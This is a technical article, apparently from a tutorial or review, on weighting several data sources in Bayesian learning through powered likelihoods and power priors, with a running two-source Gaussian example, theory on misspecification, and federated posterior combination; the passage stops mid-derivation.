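# Weighting several data sources in Bayesian learning: likelihood weights, robustness and generalisation bounds

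## Bayesian learning from several sources of data

Bayesian learning estimates unknown quantities by starting with a probability distribution over their possible values and revising it by Bayes' theorem as data come in. The data often come from several sources, such as different hospitals, or an old study and a new one. Statisticians sometimes make one dataset count for less than another by raising its likelihood to a power, called the dataset's weight. They do this because of how unweighted Bayesian learning behaves when the datasets disagree.

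Each *source* $k$ is a dataset of $n_k$ observations from its own distribution $P_k$. The *target* is the distribution on which the learner must predict well. One source may come from the target itself, such as a hospital's few records of its own patients, while the others come from elsewhere.

Medicine has many such cases, and the US Food and Drug Administration describes several in its draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). Rebyota is a faecal transplant product that prevents recurrent *C. difficile* infection. The main analysis of its phase 3 trial included data from an earlier phase 2 trial of the same product. Analyses of the diabetes drugs empagliflozin and linagliptin in children borrowed data from trials in adults. Borrowing is usually attractive because data from the target are scarce or expensive, while data from something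 similar are plentiful.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A model is a family of probability densities $p(x \mid \theta)$, one for each value of a parameter $\theta$. The *prior* $\pi(\theta)$ is the learner's distribution over $\theta$ before the data arrive. The *likelihood* is the probability (or density) of the observed data at each value of $\theta$, taken as a function of $\theta$. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two to give the *posterior*, the learner's distribution after the data:

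$$\pi(\theta \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid \theta)\,\pi(\theta)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int p(x \mid \theta)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

The constant $Z$ only makes the result integrate to one. A 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability.

With $K$ sources the learner needs the probability of all the data together at each $\theta$. Suppose the sources are independent given $\theta$, meaning that to someone who knew $\theta$, the data from one source would carry no information about the data from another. The joint probability is then a product, and if the observations within each source are independent too, the posterior is

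$$\pi(\theta \mid x_1,\dots,x_K) \;\propto\; \pi(\theta)\prod_{k=1}^{K} L_k(\theta), \qquad L_k(\theta) = \prod_{i=1}^{n_k} p(x_{k,i} \mid \theta).$$

The order of the sources doesn't affect the final posterior. A learner who updates on one hospital's records, then uses that posterior as the prior for the next hospital's, reaches the same posterior as one who updates on both at once. On the log scale the product of likelihoods becomes a sum, and many applied papers write it that way. *Calibration-guided data fusion* (2025), which estimates the parameters of a virus model from four data sources, adds up one misfit term per source and justifies the sum on the grounds that separately conducted experiments are conditionally independent.

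That independence is often easy to defend. Two hospitals that share no patients or staff are unlikely to have correlated random errors. But the product also has the same $\theta$ in every factor, so it assumes that one parameter value generated every source, and running the experiments separately does not make that true. Sloman, Martinelli and Kaski (2024), in *Proxy-informed Bayesian transfer learning with unknown sources*, give the example of a treatment whose measured effect depends on the quality of care in each clinic and on whether patients stick to the regimen. Pooling the clinics under one "treatment effect" mixes those differences into the estimate.

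Whether the sources share a parameter is a question about the subject matter. In the diabetes cases, FDA reviewers accepted that the disease progresses differently in children and adults, but they allowed the borrowing because they judged its underlying pathophysiology similar enough for the adult data to be relevant.

### A running example

Suppose the learner wants to estimate the mean of a quantity in the target population. Source A has 20 measurements from that population, with mean 1.0. Source B has 200 measurements from elsewhere, with mean 1.5. The noise is normal with a known standard deviation of 1, and the prior is flat. The posterior from $n$ measurements is then normal, centred on their average, with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$. Multiplying the two likelihoods is equivalent to pooling all 220 measurements, so the posterior is centred at $(20 \times 1.0 + 200 \times 1.5)/220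 \approx 1.455$.

| Data used | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1.0 | 0.224 | 0.56 to 1.44 |
| B alone | 1.5 | 0.071 | 1.36 to 1.64 |
| A and B pooled | 1.455 | 0.067 | 1.32 to 1.59 |

If A and B measure the same thing, pooling them is correct and cuts the standard deviation to less than a third. But if B's measurements are half a unit too high, pooling gives badly wrong results. The probability that $\theta$ lies below 1.1 is about 67% using A alone and falls to less than one in ten million after pooling.

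The pooled standard deviation depends only on the number of measurements and the assumed noise, not on the gap between the two averages. If B's average had been 15, the pooled mean would have been 13.7 and the standard deviation would still have been 0.067.

It is also not obvious from these data that B is biased. The difference between the two sample means has a standard error of $\sqrt{1/20 + 1/200} = 0.235$, so a gap of 0.5 is about 2.1 standard errors. Two sources with the same true mean would produce a gap at least that large about one time in thirty. The gap is a reason to suspect bias, but discarding B on this evidence alone would be a mistake.

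### Risk, log loss and KL divergence

Saying where the pooled posterior goes in general takes a few more definitions. A loss $\ell(\theta, x)$ scores how badly the parameter value $\theta$ does on an observation $x$. The *log loss* is $-\log p(x \mid \theta)$, which is large when the model gave the observation a low density. The *risk* of $\theta$ on source $k$ is its expected loss on a fresh observation from that source, and the *empirical risk* is its average loss on the observations in hand:

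$$R_k(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_k}\,\ell(\theta, x), \qquad \hat R_k(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k} \ell(\theta, x_{k,i}).$$

The learner can compute the empirical risk but not the risk, since $P_k$ is unknown. With several sources it is natural to average these quantities using relative weights $\alpha_k$ that sum to one, as *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) does for both. Ordinary Bayesian pooling already makes a choice of this kind. Under log loss, with $n = \sum_k n_k$,

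$$-\log \prod_k L_k(\theta) = \sum_k n_k \hat R_k(\theta) = n \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\hat R_k(\theta),$$

so the relative weight of each source is its share of the observations, $\alpha_k = n_k/n$.

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far one distribution is from another. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ with densities $p$ and $q$ it is the expected log ratio of the densities under the first,

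$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right].$$

The divergence is never negative, and is zero only when $P$ and $Q$ are the same. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes its value. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means $\delta$ apart, the divergence is $\delta^2/2$, so a gap of 0.5 gives 0.125 nats per observation.

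Under log loss, the risk $R_k(\theta)$ equals the entropy of $P_k$ plus $\mathrm{KL}(P_k \,\|\, p_\theta)$, where $p_\theta$ is the model's distribution at $\theta$. The entropy does not depend on $\theta$, so the parameter value with the lowest risk on a source is the one whose distribution is closest to that source in KL divergence.

A model is *misspecified* when none of its parameter values matches the distribution of the data. If the sources have different distributions, the pooled model is misspecified even when the model fits each source perfectly on its own. If the true means in the running example are 1.0 and 1.5, one normal distribution describes A exactly and another describes B, but no single $\theta$ describes both.

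### Where the pooled posterior settles

When all the data come from a single distribution, the posterior typically concentrates on the parameter value with the smallest KL divergence from the truth as data accumulate. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, trace this result back to work by Berk in 1966. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved a version general enough for models with infinitely many parameters. These results do not cover sources that disagree, because their observations do not share a distribution. Ramamoorthi and colleagues extend their results to independent observations with different distributions, but they assume that a single $\theta$ is the best fit for all of them, which is false when the sources disagree.

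A theorem that does apply comes from Miller (2019), in *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors*. Write the posterior as proportional to $\exp(-n f_n(\theta))\,\pi(\theta)$, where $f_n(\theta)$ is the average loss over all the data. Suppose that

- $f_n(\theta)$ approaches some limit $f(\theta)$ at every $\theta$, and $f$ is continuous at a point $\theta_0$;
- outside any neighbourhood of $\theta_0$, the average loss eventually stays above $f(\theta_0)$ by a fixed margin;
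- the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of $\theta_0$.

Then the posterior probability of every neighbourhood of $\theta_0$ tends to one. If the average loss at $\theta$ exceeds the minimum by $\varepsilon$, updating multiplies the density at $\theta$, relative to that at $\theta_0$, by about $e^{-n\varepsilon}$, which is close to zero for large $n$. The argument does not require a correct model or identically distributed data.

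Now let the sources grow while each keeps its share $n_k/n$ of the total. Under log loss the limit is $f(\theta) = \sum_k (n_k/n) R_k(\theta)$. Dropping the entropies, which do not depend on $\theta$, leaves

$$\theta_0 = \arg\min_\theta \sum_k n_k\, \mathrm{KL}(P_k \,\|\, p_\theta).$$

The pooled posterior concentrates on the value with the smallest sample-size-weighted KL divergence from the sources. If the true means in the running example are 1.0 and 1.5, this value minimises $20(1.0-\theta)^2/2 + 200(1.5-\theta)^2/2$ and is again 1.455. At this value, the divergence from A, the target, is 0.103 nats and the divergence from B is only 0.001, because A is the smaller source.

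Collecting more data in the same proportions does not move the centre of the posterior closer to the true target mean. Miller also shows that, for smooth enough losses, the posterior approaches a normal distribution whose variance shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, drops the smoothness conditions where the log likelihood is concave in the parameter, as it is in the example. With 2,000 measurements from A and 20,000 from B, the centre would still be near 1.455 and the standard deviation would be 0.0067. The true target mean of 1.0 would be 67 standard deviations from the centre, up from about seven.

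Misspecification can also give the posterior the wrong width. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, explain that the posterior variance need not match the sampling variance of the estimate, so a nominal 95% region may contain even the KL-closest value much less than 95% of the time. The running example does not have this problem, since an average of 220 measurements with unit noise has a standard deviation of 0.067, the same as the posterior. (If the true noise standard deviation were 2 but the model still assumed 1, the average would have a standard deviation of 0.135 and the posterior standard deviation would stay at 0.067.) The pooled interval is therefore a valid interval for the sample-size-weighted compromise, but the learner wanted the mean of the target.

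Sloman and colleagues use the term *negative transfer* for cases in which using the source data makes a learner do worse on the target. The harm is greater when the source dataset is large. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, analyses one historical study and one current study and concludes that giving full weight to a large, incompatible historical study is far worse than using no historical data.

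### Bayes' rule as an optimisation problem

There is another way to write Bayes' rule that makes it easier to see what one might change. Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2022), in *An Optimization-centric View on Bayes' Rule*, trace it to work by Csiszár and by Donsker and Varadhan in 1975. Among all probability distributions $q$ over $\theta$, the posterior is the one that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q}\Big[-\log \prod_k L_k(\theta)\Big] + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi).$$

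The expectation is small when $q$ gives high probability to parameter values that fit the data, and the KL term is small when $q$ stays close to the prior. Without the KL term, the solution would put all its probability on the best-fitting value.

Expanding the KL term and merging the logarithms turns the objective into $\mathbb{E}_q[\log q(\theta) - \log(\pi(\theta)\prod_k L_k(\theta))]$. Since $\pi(\theta)\prod_k L_k(\theta)$ is $Z$ times the posterior density, the objective equals $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \text{posterior}) - \log Z$. The term $\log Z$ does not depend on $q$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its arguments coincide, so the minimiser is the posterior.

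In terms of the sources, the objective is

$$\sum_k n_k\, \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q}\big[\hat R_k(\theta)\big] + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi).$$

Each source has a coefficient equal to its sample size, and the target gets no special treatment. This form also resembles PAC-Bayes bounds, which are upper limits on the true risk of models drawn from a posterior.

*Generalised Bayes* keeps the structure and changes the data term. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, allow any loss in place of the negative log likelihood. For instance, a learner who wants to estimate a median can use $|\theta - x|$ without modelling the full distribution. They prove that the penalty for leaving the prior must be the KL divergence if updating on two observations in turn is to give the same posterior as updating on both together. They also allow a scale factor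 $w > 0$ on the loss. As $w$ goes to zero, the posterior returns to the prior, and as $w$ grows, it concentrates around the best-fitting value of $\theta$.

Bissiri and colleagues address misspecification by defining the parameter of interest as the value that minimises expected loss under whatever distribution the data come from, so the update makes sense whether or not the model is true. This is reasonable for a single source. With several, that distribution is a mixture of the sources in proportion to their sample sizes, which may reflect only who had the budget to collect the most data. A learner with a particular target has no reason to want the best fit to that mixture.

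Researchers disagree somewhat about when $w$ should differ from 1. Bissiri and colleagues treat the scale as settled for log loss but open for other losses. Wu and Martin think the learner must choose it whenever the model is misspecified, because multiplying a loss by a constant does not move its minimiser. But a single scale for all the data would not move the centre back towards A in the running example. Raising the whole pooled likelihood to the power 0.1 widens the standard deviation from 0.067 to 0.213 and leaves the centre at 1.455. To move the centre, the learner has to scale the two sources differently by giving each source's likelihood its own power $w_k$.

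## What a weight on a source's likelihood means

Let $w_k \ge 0$ be the power on source $k$'s likelihood. The *weighted posterior* is the prior times the product of the powered likelihoods, normalised over $\theta$:

$$\pi_w(\theta \mid x_1,\dots,x_K) = \frac{\pi(\theta)\prod_k L_k(\theta)^{w_k}}{Z_w}, \qquad Z_w = \int \pi(\theta)\prod_k L_k(\theta)^{w_k}\,d\theta .$$

A source with weight 1 counts in full, and a source with weight 0 has no effect. The constant $Z_w$ must be positive and finite, as Bissiri and colleagues require for any update of this kind. If the prior is flat and every weight is 0, $Z_w$ is infinite and there is no posterior. Here the learner chooses the weights as constants, although some statisticians put a prior on them instead.

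Medical statisticians usually leave the target's weight at 1 and lower the others. They multiply the initial prior by the discounted historical likelihoods, call the result a *power prior*, and update it with the target's data by the ordinary Bayes' rule. *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reviews the version with a separate weight for each historical dataset. Informal weighting is older and more common. *Combining cosmological datasets* (Hobson, Bridle and Lahav, 2002) points out that cosmologists who drop inconsistent datasets are already using weights of 0 and 1, and criticises the practice as subjective.

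The weighted posterior also solves an optimisation problem. Under log loss $-w_k \log L_k(\theta) = w_k n_k \hat R_k(\theta)$, so for any distribution $q$ over $\theta$

$$\sum_k w_k n_k\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\hat R_k(\theta)\big] + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log\frac{q(\theta)}{\pi(\theta)\prod_k L_k(\theta)^{w_k}}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_w) - \log Z_w .$$

The minimiser is the posterior, $q = \pi_w$. The only change from ordinary Bayes is that $w_k$ multiplies source $k$'s loss.

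The weights do two jobs, which are easier to see after a change of variables. Let $\lambda = \sum_k w_k n_k$ be the overall strength of the data, and let $\alpha_k = w_k n_k/\lambda$ be source $k$'s relative weight, so that $w_k = \lambda\alpha_k/n_k$. The objective becomes

$$\lambda \sum_k \alpha_k\, \mathbb{E}_q\big[\hat R_k(\theta)\big] + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi).$$

The relative weights $\alpha_k$ determine which parameter value fits best, and $\lambda$ determines how far the data can move the posterior from the prior. If $\lambda$ grows while the relative weights stay the same, then by Miller's theorem the posterior concentrates at the $\theta$ that minimises $\sum_k \alpha_k\,\mathrm{KL}(P_k\,\|\,p_\theta)$. The learner therefore chooses the compromise between the sources, which in ordinary pooling is determined by the sample sizes.

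### The Gaussian case

Suppose every source has normal noise with known variance $\sigma^2$, and the prior is flat. As a function of $\theta$, the powered likelihood of source $k$ is proportional to $\exp\{-w_k n_k(\theta - \bar x_k)^2/2\sigma^2\}$, where $\bar x_k$ is the source's average. Multiplying these factors and completing the square gives a normal posterior with

$$\text{mean} = \frac{\sum_k w_k n_k \bar x_k}{\sum_k w_k n_k}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sum_k w_k n_k}.$$

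The product $w_k n_k$ is the *borrowed sample size* of source $k$, the number of full-weight observations it counts as. In the running example, source A keeps its weight of 1 and its 20 measurements. Different weights on B then give the following posteriors.

| $w_B$ | Borrowed sample size of B | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.224 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 1.045 | 0.213 |
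| 0.1 | 20 | 1.25 | 0.158 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1.417 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 200 | 1.455 | 0.067 |

At $w_B = 0.1$ the two sources count equally, and the centre lies halfway between their averages. A weight of 0.5 hardly moves the centre from its pooled value, because B has ten times as many measurements as A. If B had 20,000 measurements, then even at a weight of 0.1 it would count as 2,000 observations against A's 20, and the centre would be 1.495. *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (2026), a review, warns that a large source can dominate the posterior even when it conflicts with the target.

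So 0.1 has no fixed meaning until the learner knows why B deserves a discount. Three readings of the number are common.

### Fractional copies of the data

Raising a likelihood to the power 2 has the same effect as entering every observation twice, so a power of 0.1 can be read as entering a tenth of each observation. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) shows this for success-or-failure data with a beta prior, where the weight multiplies the historical counts. At weight 0.1, a historical trial with 60 successes in 100 patients adds 6 successes and 4 failures. Chen and colleagues also take the weight times the sample size, $w_k n_k$, as the approximate effective sample size of the power prior.

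Giving B's likelihood a weight of 0.1 differs from keeping a random 20 of its 200 measurements. The average of those 20 would have a standard error of 0.224, while weighting uses the average of all 200, which has a standard error of 0.071. The two methods are related, because averaging the log likelihood over all possible subsamples of 20 gives 0.1 times the full log likelihood.

The copies reading describes the calculation correctly but doesn't justify it. If the 200 measurements of B are independent and measure the right quantity, the learner should count each one in full.

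### Inflated noise

With normal data, raising the likelihood to the power $w$ is equivalent to multiplying the noise precision by $w$, so the noise variance becomes $\sigma^2/w$. Giving B a weight of 0.1 therefore has the same effect as increasing its noise standard deviation from 1 to 3.16. *Power priors for replication studies* (Pawel, Aust and colleagues, 2022) uses the same form, in which an original study with estimate $\hat\theta_o$ and standard error $\sigma_o$ yields the power prior $N(\hat\theta_o, \sigma_o^2/w)$.

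The learner can check this against the data. Two hundred measurements determine their own standard deviation to within about 10%, so if B's measurements scatter around their average with a standard deviation near 1, they rule out noise of 3.16. The reading also fails if the model has to learn $\sigma$. The likelihood $\sigma^{-n}\exp\{-\sum_i (x_i-\theta)^2/2\sigma^2\}$ peaks at the same $\sigma$ whatever power the learner raises it to, so the weighted analysis still estimates the noise at about 1, but with less confidence.

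Many models have no such noisier version. In *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) prove when a loss-based update coincides with ordinary Bayes under some likelihood. For a powered likelihood, their condition requires a factor $c(x)$, free of $\theta$, that makes $c(x)\,p(x\mid\theta)^w$ a probability distribution over $x$ at every $\theta$. Normal data with known variance meet this condition with a constant $c$. Coin tosses don't, because the two outcomes have powered probabilities $\theta^w$ and $(1-\theta)^w$, and the cases $\theta = 1$ and $\theta = 0$ force $c(x)$ to be 1 for both outcomes. At $\theta = 0.5$ and $w = 0.5$, the probabilities would then sum to 1.41 instead of 1.

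McAlinn and Takanashi call the result in such cases a *decision posterior*, a distribution that balances expected loss against distance from a default, rather than a belief conditional on data. As a result, $Z_w$ is no longer the probability of the data under the model, so the learner cannot use it to compare models as it would an ordinary marginal likelihood.

### A shared random offset

The discount makes more sense if all of B's measurements may be off by the same unknown amount. Let

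$$x_{k,i} = \theta + b_k + \varepsilon_{k,i}, \qquad b_k \sim N(0,\tau^2), \qquad \varepsilon_{k,i} \sim N(0,\sigma^2),$$

where the offset $b_k$ is common to the whole source and independent of the other sources' offsets. The target has no offset. Differences between measurements within a source involve neither $\theta$ nor $b_k$, so all the information about $\theta$ is in the average, and

$$\bar x_k \mid \theta \;\sim\; N\!\left(\theta,\; \tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n_k}\right).$$

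The weighted likelihood treats $\bar x_k$ as normal with variance $\sigma^2/(w_k n_k)$. The two agree when $\sigma^2/(w_k n_k) = \tau^2 + \sigma^2/n_k$, or

$$w_k = \frac{1}{1 + n_k\tau^2/\sigma^2}.$$

This equivalence is exact for normal data with known variances. Gravestock and Held (2017) derive it in *Power Priors Based on Multiple Historical Studies for Binary Outcomes* by writing the inflated variance as a sum. They allow each source its own $\tau_k^2$ and trace the offset model to Pocock (1976). A weight of 0.1 on B's 200 measurements corresponds to $\tau^2 = 0.045$, or a typical offset of about 0.21. With this offset variance, the gap between the averages of A and B has a standard deviation of 0.316, so the observed gap of 0.5 is consistent with the model.

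The formula also shows how the weight should change with the size of the source. Keeping $\tau = 0.212$:

| $n_B$ | $w_B$ | Borrowed sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.526 | 10.5 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 20 |
| 2,000 | 0.011 | 22.0 |
| 20,000 | 0.0011 | 22.2 |

Source B never counts for more than $\sigma^2/\tau^2 = 22.2$ observations, however much data it supplies, because more measurements reduce the noise but not the offset. A learner who keeps $w_B = 0.1$ as B grows implicitly assumes that the offset shrinks in proportion to the sampling error. Pawel and colleagues similarly object that the weight measures how much studies differ relative to the original study's variance, not on an absolute scale. They find the power prior unnatural from this point of view, and it seems easier to ask a doctor how far two hospitals' true rates might differ than to ask for a power.

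Their own formula has an extra factor of 2 because it comes from a hierarchical model, in which the target's and source's parameters each vary around a common mean with variance $\tau^2$. The difference between them has variance $2\tau^2$, so the weight is $1/(1 + 2n_k\tau^2/\sigma^2)$. In the running example, this lowers $w_B$ from 0.1 to 0.053.

With several sources the two models differ by much more. In the hierarchical model the target's own deviation from the common mean enters every comparison with a source, so the sources' errors are correlated. Shen, Psioda and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Connection Between the Normalized Power Prior and Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, work out the weights that reproduce its posterior. If $s_k = 1/(1+n_k\tau^2/\sigma^2)$ is the independent-offset weight, their result becomes

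$$w_k = \frac{s_k}{1 + \sum_j (1 - s_j)},$$

with the sum running over the sources other than the target. Each source's weight now depends on how many others there are. Ten very large sources with $\tau^2 = 0.045$ count for about 222 observations if their offsets are independent errors around the target. In the hierarchical model they count for only 20, since even perfect knowledge of the common mean leaves the target's own deviation unknown.

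A learner should therefore decide whether the sources scatter around the target or the target is just another member of the group. Independent offsets are reasonable if the sources are flawed attempts to measure the target. If the target is a hospital and the sources are ten other hospitals, the hierarchical model usually seems more plausible, because no one hospital is the centre around which the others scatter.

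### Two effective sample sizes

The weighted posterior reports a variance of $\sigma^2/\lambda$, as if the learner had $\lambda = \sum_k w_k n_k$ observations. That need not be the sampling variance of its centre. The centre is the weighted average $\sum_k \alpha_k \bar x_k$, and with noise variance $\sigma^2$ in every source its sampling variance is

$$\sigma^2\sum_k \frac{\alpha_k^2}{n_k} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_k \alpha_k^2/n_k} = \frac{\lambda^2}{\sum_k w_k^2 n_k}.$$

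When no weight exceeds 1, $w_k^2 \le w_k$, so $\sum_k w_k^2 n_k \le \lambda$ and $n_{\text{eff}} \ge \lambda$. The posterior variance is therefore at least as large as the sampling variance of the posterior centre, and strictly larger if any source has a weight between 0 and 1. With $w_B = 0.1$, the total weighted sample size $\lambda$ is 40 but $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 72.7, so the posterior standard deviation is 0.158 while the standard error of the centre is 0.117.

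Whether this extra width is enough depends on how biased B really is:

| True offset of B | Root-mean-square error of the centre | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.117 | 99% |
| Random, with standard deviation 0.212 | 0.158 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.276 | 70% |

If B matches the target, the intervals are too wide. If the offset is random with the assumed variance, they are right on average, because the offset adds $\alpha_B^2\tau^2 = 0.011$ to the sampling variance of 0.014, and the total of 0.025 equals the stated variance of $1/40$. But a fixed offset of 0.5 moves the expected centre by 0.25, which the stated variance does not account for. As with ordinary pooling, more data at the same weights would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

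One can force the two sample sizes to agree. *Amortized Localized Posterior Inference for Model Calibration* (2026), which calibrates an ocean turbulence model, starts with observation weights that sum to one and multiplies the weighted log likelihood by the effective sample size. In the running example, with $\alpha_A = \alpha_B = 0.5$, this sets $\lambda = 72.7$ and gives weights of 1.82 on A and 0.18 on B. The posterior standard deviation becomes 0.117, which is correct if B is unbiased, but the interval no longer allows for an offset.

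Others avoid the problem by not weighting. *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (2026) compares methods for small survey samples and fits four of them to unweighted counts, on the grounds that a weighted likelihood would distort the effective sample size and miscalibrate the posterior. Those four methods therefore estimate a different quantity, which differs from the weighted one by 2 percentage points on average and 13 at most.

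### Importance weights, model averages and mixtures

Several other techniques attach weights to likelihoods or posteriors, and they behave differently.

*Importance weights* apply to single observations. *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World* (Thomas, Denault and colleagues, 2026) raises each observation's likelihood to the power $q(x)/g(x)$, where $g$ is the density of the source and $q$ that of the target. The expected weighted loss under the source then equals the expected loss under $q$, the risk on the target, because $g(x)$ cancels. This can remove the bias of a source, provided the source covers every region where the target has probability. A single weight on the whole source only reduces the source's influence and cannot remove its bias, since $w_k R_k(\theta)$ has the same minimiser as $R_k(\theta)$.

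The density ratio is hard to estimate. Thomas and colleagues simulated 200 observations from a source with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, plus 50 from a target with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. With the true ratio, the root-mean-square error for the target mean was 0.072, compared with 0.129 from the 50 target observations alone. When a classifier estimated the ratio, the error rose to 1.107, slightly worse than ignoring the mismatch.

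Their intervals also erred in the opposite direction from those in the table above. Importance weights average about 1, so some are larger, and the posterior understated the sampling variance in every weighted analysis they ran. Thomas and colleagues note that in general either the posterior variance or the sampling variance can be larger.

*Model averaging* assigns weights to several models of one dataset, whereas source weights apply to several datasets under one model. The mathematics also differs. *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions* (2026) contrasts the average of the models' log losses, $-\sum_j v_j \log p_j(y)$, with the log loss of their averaged prediction, $-\log\sum_j v_j p_j(y)$. The second is never larger than the first, because the logarithm is concave. Weighted posteriors and standard PAC-Bayes bounds involve averages of log losses, as in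 the first expression.

*Linear mixing* adds posteriors instead of multiplying powers of likelihoods. An equal mixture of the posterior from A alone and the posterior from B alone has mean 1.25, the same as the weighted posterior at $w_B = 0.1$, but its standard deviation is 0.30 instead of 0.158. The difference is much larger when the sources conflict badly. If B's average were 15, the weighted posterior would be a narrow peak at 8, a value that neither source supports. The mixture would show the disagreement as two peaks, at 1 and 15.

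The prior can also be a mixture. *Alternative prior specifications and extension to hybrid-controlled trials in Bayesian designs* (2026) derives the posterior from a two-component mixture prior, where Bayes' theorem multiplies each component's probability by how well it predicted the target's data. Suppose the learner gives probability 0.5 to B's posterior and 0.5 to a vague normal distribution with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1. A's data lower the probability of the first component to 0.34. Unlike a fixed power on a likelihood, a mixture weight is a probability that changes with the data.

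### Duplicates, wrong noise levels and weights above 1

Suppose a hospital and a national registry both report the same 200 measurements, which have likelihood $L(\theta)$, and the learner treats the two reports as independent. Multiplying their likelihoods gives $L(\theta)^2$, as if there were 400 measurements. Weights of one half give $L(\theta)^{1/2}L(\theta)^{1/2} = L(\theta)$, which is the correct likelihood for any model. Any two weights that sum to one give the same result. The weights here correct for a false assumption of independence, not for bias.

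Robbe, Andersson and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian calibration with summary statistics for the prediction of xenon diffusion*, use the same device deliberately. They had access only to the published means and error bars from old nuclear fuel experiments, so they generated many synthetic datasets for each experiment. They averaged the log likelihoods of these datasets instead of adding them, so that generating more datasets would not add evidence.

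A single weight per source cannot correct for partial duplication. If the hospital and the registry share only half their records, the learner should halve the weight of the shared records and leave the others unchanged. Two sources can also share an offset without sharing any data, perhaps because the same laboratory processed both. With 200 measurements each and $\tau^2 = 0.045$, independent offsets would justify a weight of 0.1 on each source, for a borrowed total of 40. If the offset is the same, the two sources act as one source of 400 measurements, so the right weight is 0.053 and the borrowed total is only 21.

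Suppose a source has the right mean, but its measurements have a standard deviation of 2 where the model assumes 1. The correct likelihood for $\theta$ has a quarter of the assumed precision, so the right weight is $1/4$. This is the one case in which the inflated-noise reading is literally true, and the weight stays at $1/4$ however large the source becomes. For a source of 200 measurements, the same weight could also represent a random offset with $\tau^2 = 0.015$, but then the weight should fall as the source grows. If the model learns one $\sigma$ for all the sources, a weight of $1/4$ does not stop the noisy source from raising the estimate of $\sigma$, so it would be better to give that source its own noise parameter.

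The same reasoning allows weights above 1. If a source's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the model assumes 1, the source should get a weight of 4. The same weight is right if each recorded value is the average of four measurements but the model treats it as a single measurement. Pawel and colleagues exclude weights above 1 because they yield a prior with more information than the original study supplied. That is a good rule when the model assumes the correct noise level. The offset model leads to the same rule, since a weight above 1 would require a negative $\tau^2$.

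Weights above 1 can also appear by accident. Robbe and colleagues had five datasets of between 8 and 104 measurements and, to keep the largest from dominating, tried relative weights proportional to $1/n_k$. Under their scaling, every dataset counts as about 15 measurements, so the largest gets a weight of 0.15 and the smallest gets 1.9. The weight of 1.9 is justified only if the smallest dataset's likelihood assumes noise about 1.4 times too large, and wanting to balance the datasets is not evidence that it does.

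## Weights when the data stay with separate learners

Computing the weighted posterior requires every source's likelihood, but hospitals often cannot combine their patient records. Each hospital can instead compute and share a posterior from its own data. *BFI* (2026), an R package for medical centres in this position, relies on the fact that the local posteriors and their priors determine the posterior from the combined data.

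Suppose learner $k$ starts from a prior $\pi_k$ and obtains the local posterior $p_k(\theta) \propto \pi_k(\theta) L_k(\theta)$. Dividing by the prior gives back the likelihood, up to a constant. Anyone who holds all the local posteriors and priors can therefore compute

$$\pi_w(\theta) \;\propto\; \pi(\theta)\prod_{k=1}^K \left(\frac{p_k(\theta)}{\pi_k(\theta)}\right)^{w_k}$$

for any weights, without seeing a single observation.

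A learner can rarely send a whole function of $\theta$, so *BFI* uses a normal approximation. It needs only the peak $\hat\theta_k$ of each local posterior and a matrix $H_k$, which is minus the second derivative of the log posterior at the peak. If the priors are normal with mean zero, with precision matrices $\Lambda_k$ at the centres and $\Lambda$ for the combined analysis, the weighted posterior is approximately normal with

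$$\text{precision } H = \Lambda + \sum_k w_k (H_k - \Lambda_k), \qquad \text{mean } H^{-1}\sum_k w_k H_k\hat\theta_k .$$

A coordinator can try different weights without going back to the centres, although the approximation may be poor for a centre with few patients.

### Counting the prior once

It is tempting to skip the division and just multiply the local posteriors. If all $K$ learners use the same prior, this gives

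$$\prod_{k=1}^K p_k(\theta) \;\propto\; \prod_{k=1}^K \pi(\theta)L_k(\theta) = \pi(\theta)^K \prod_{k=1}^K L_k(\theta).$$

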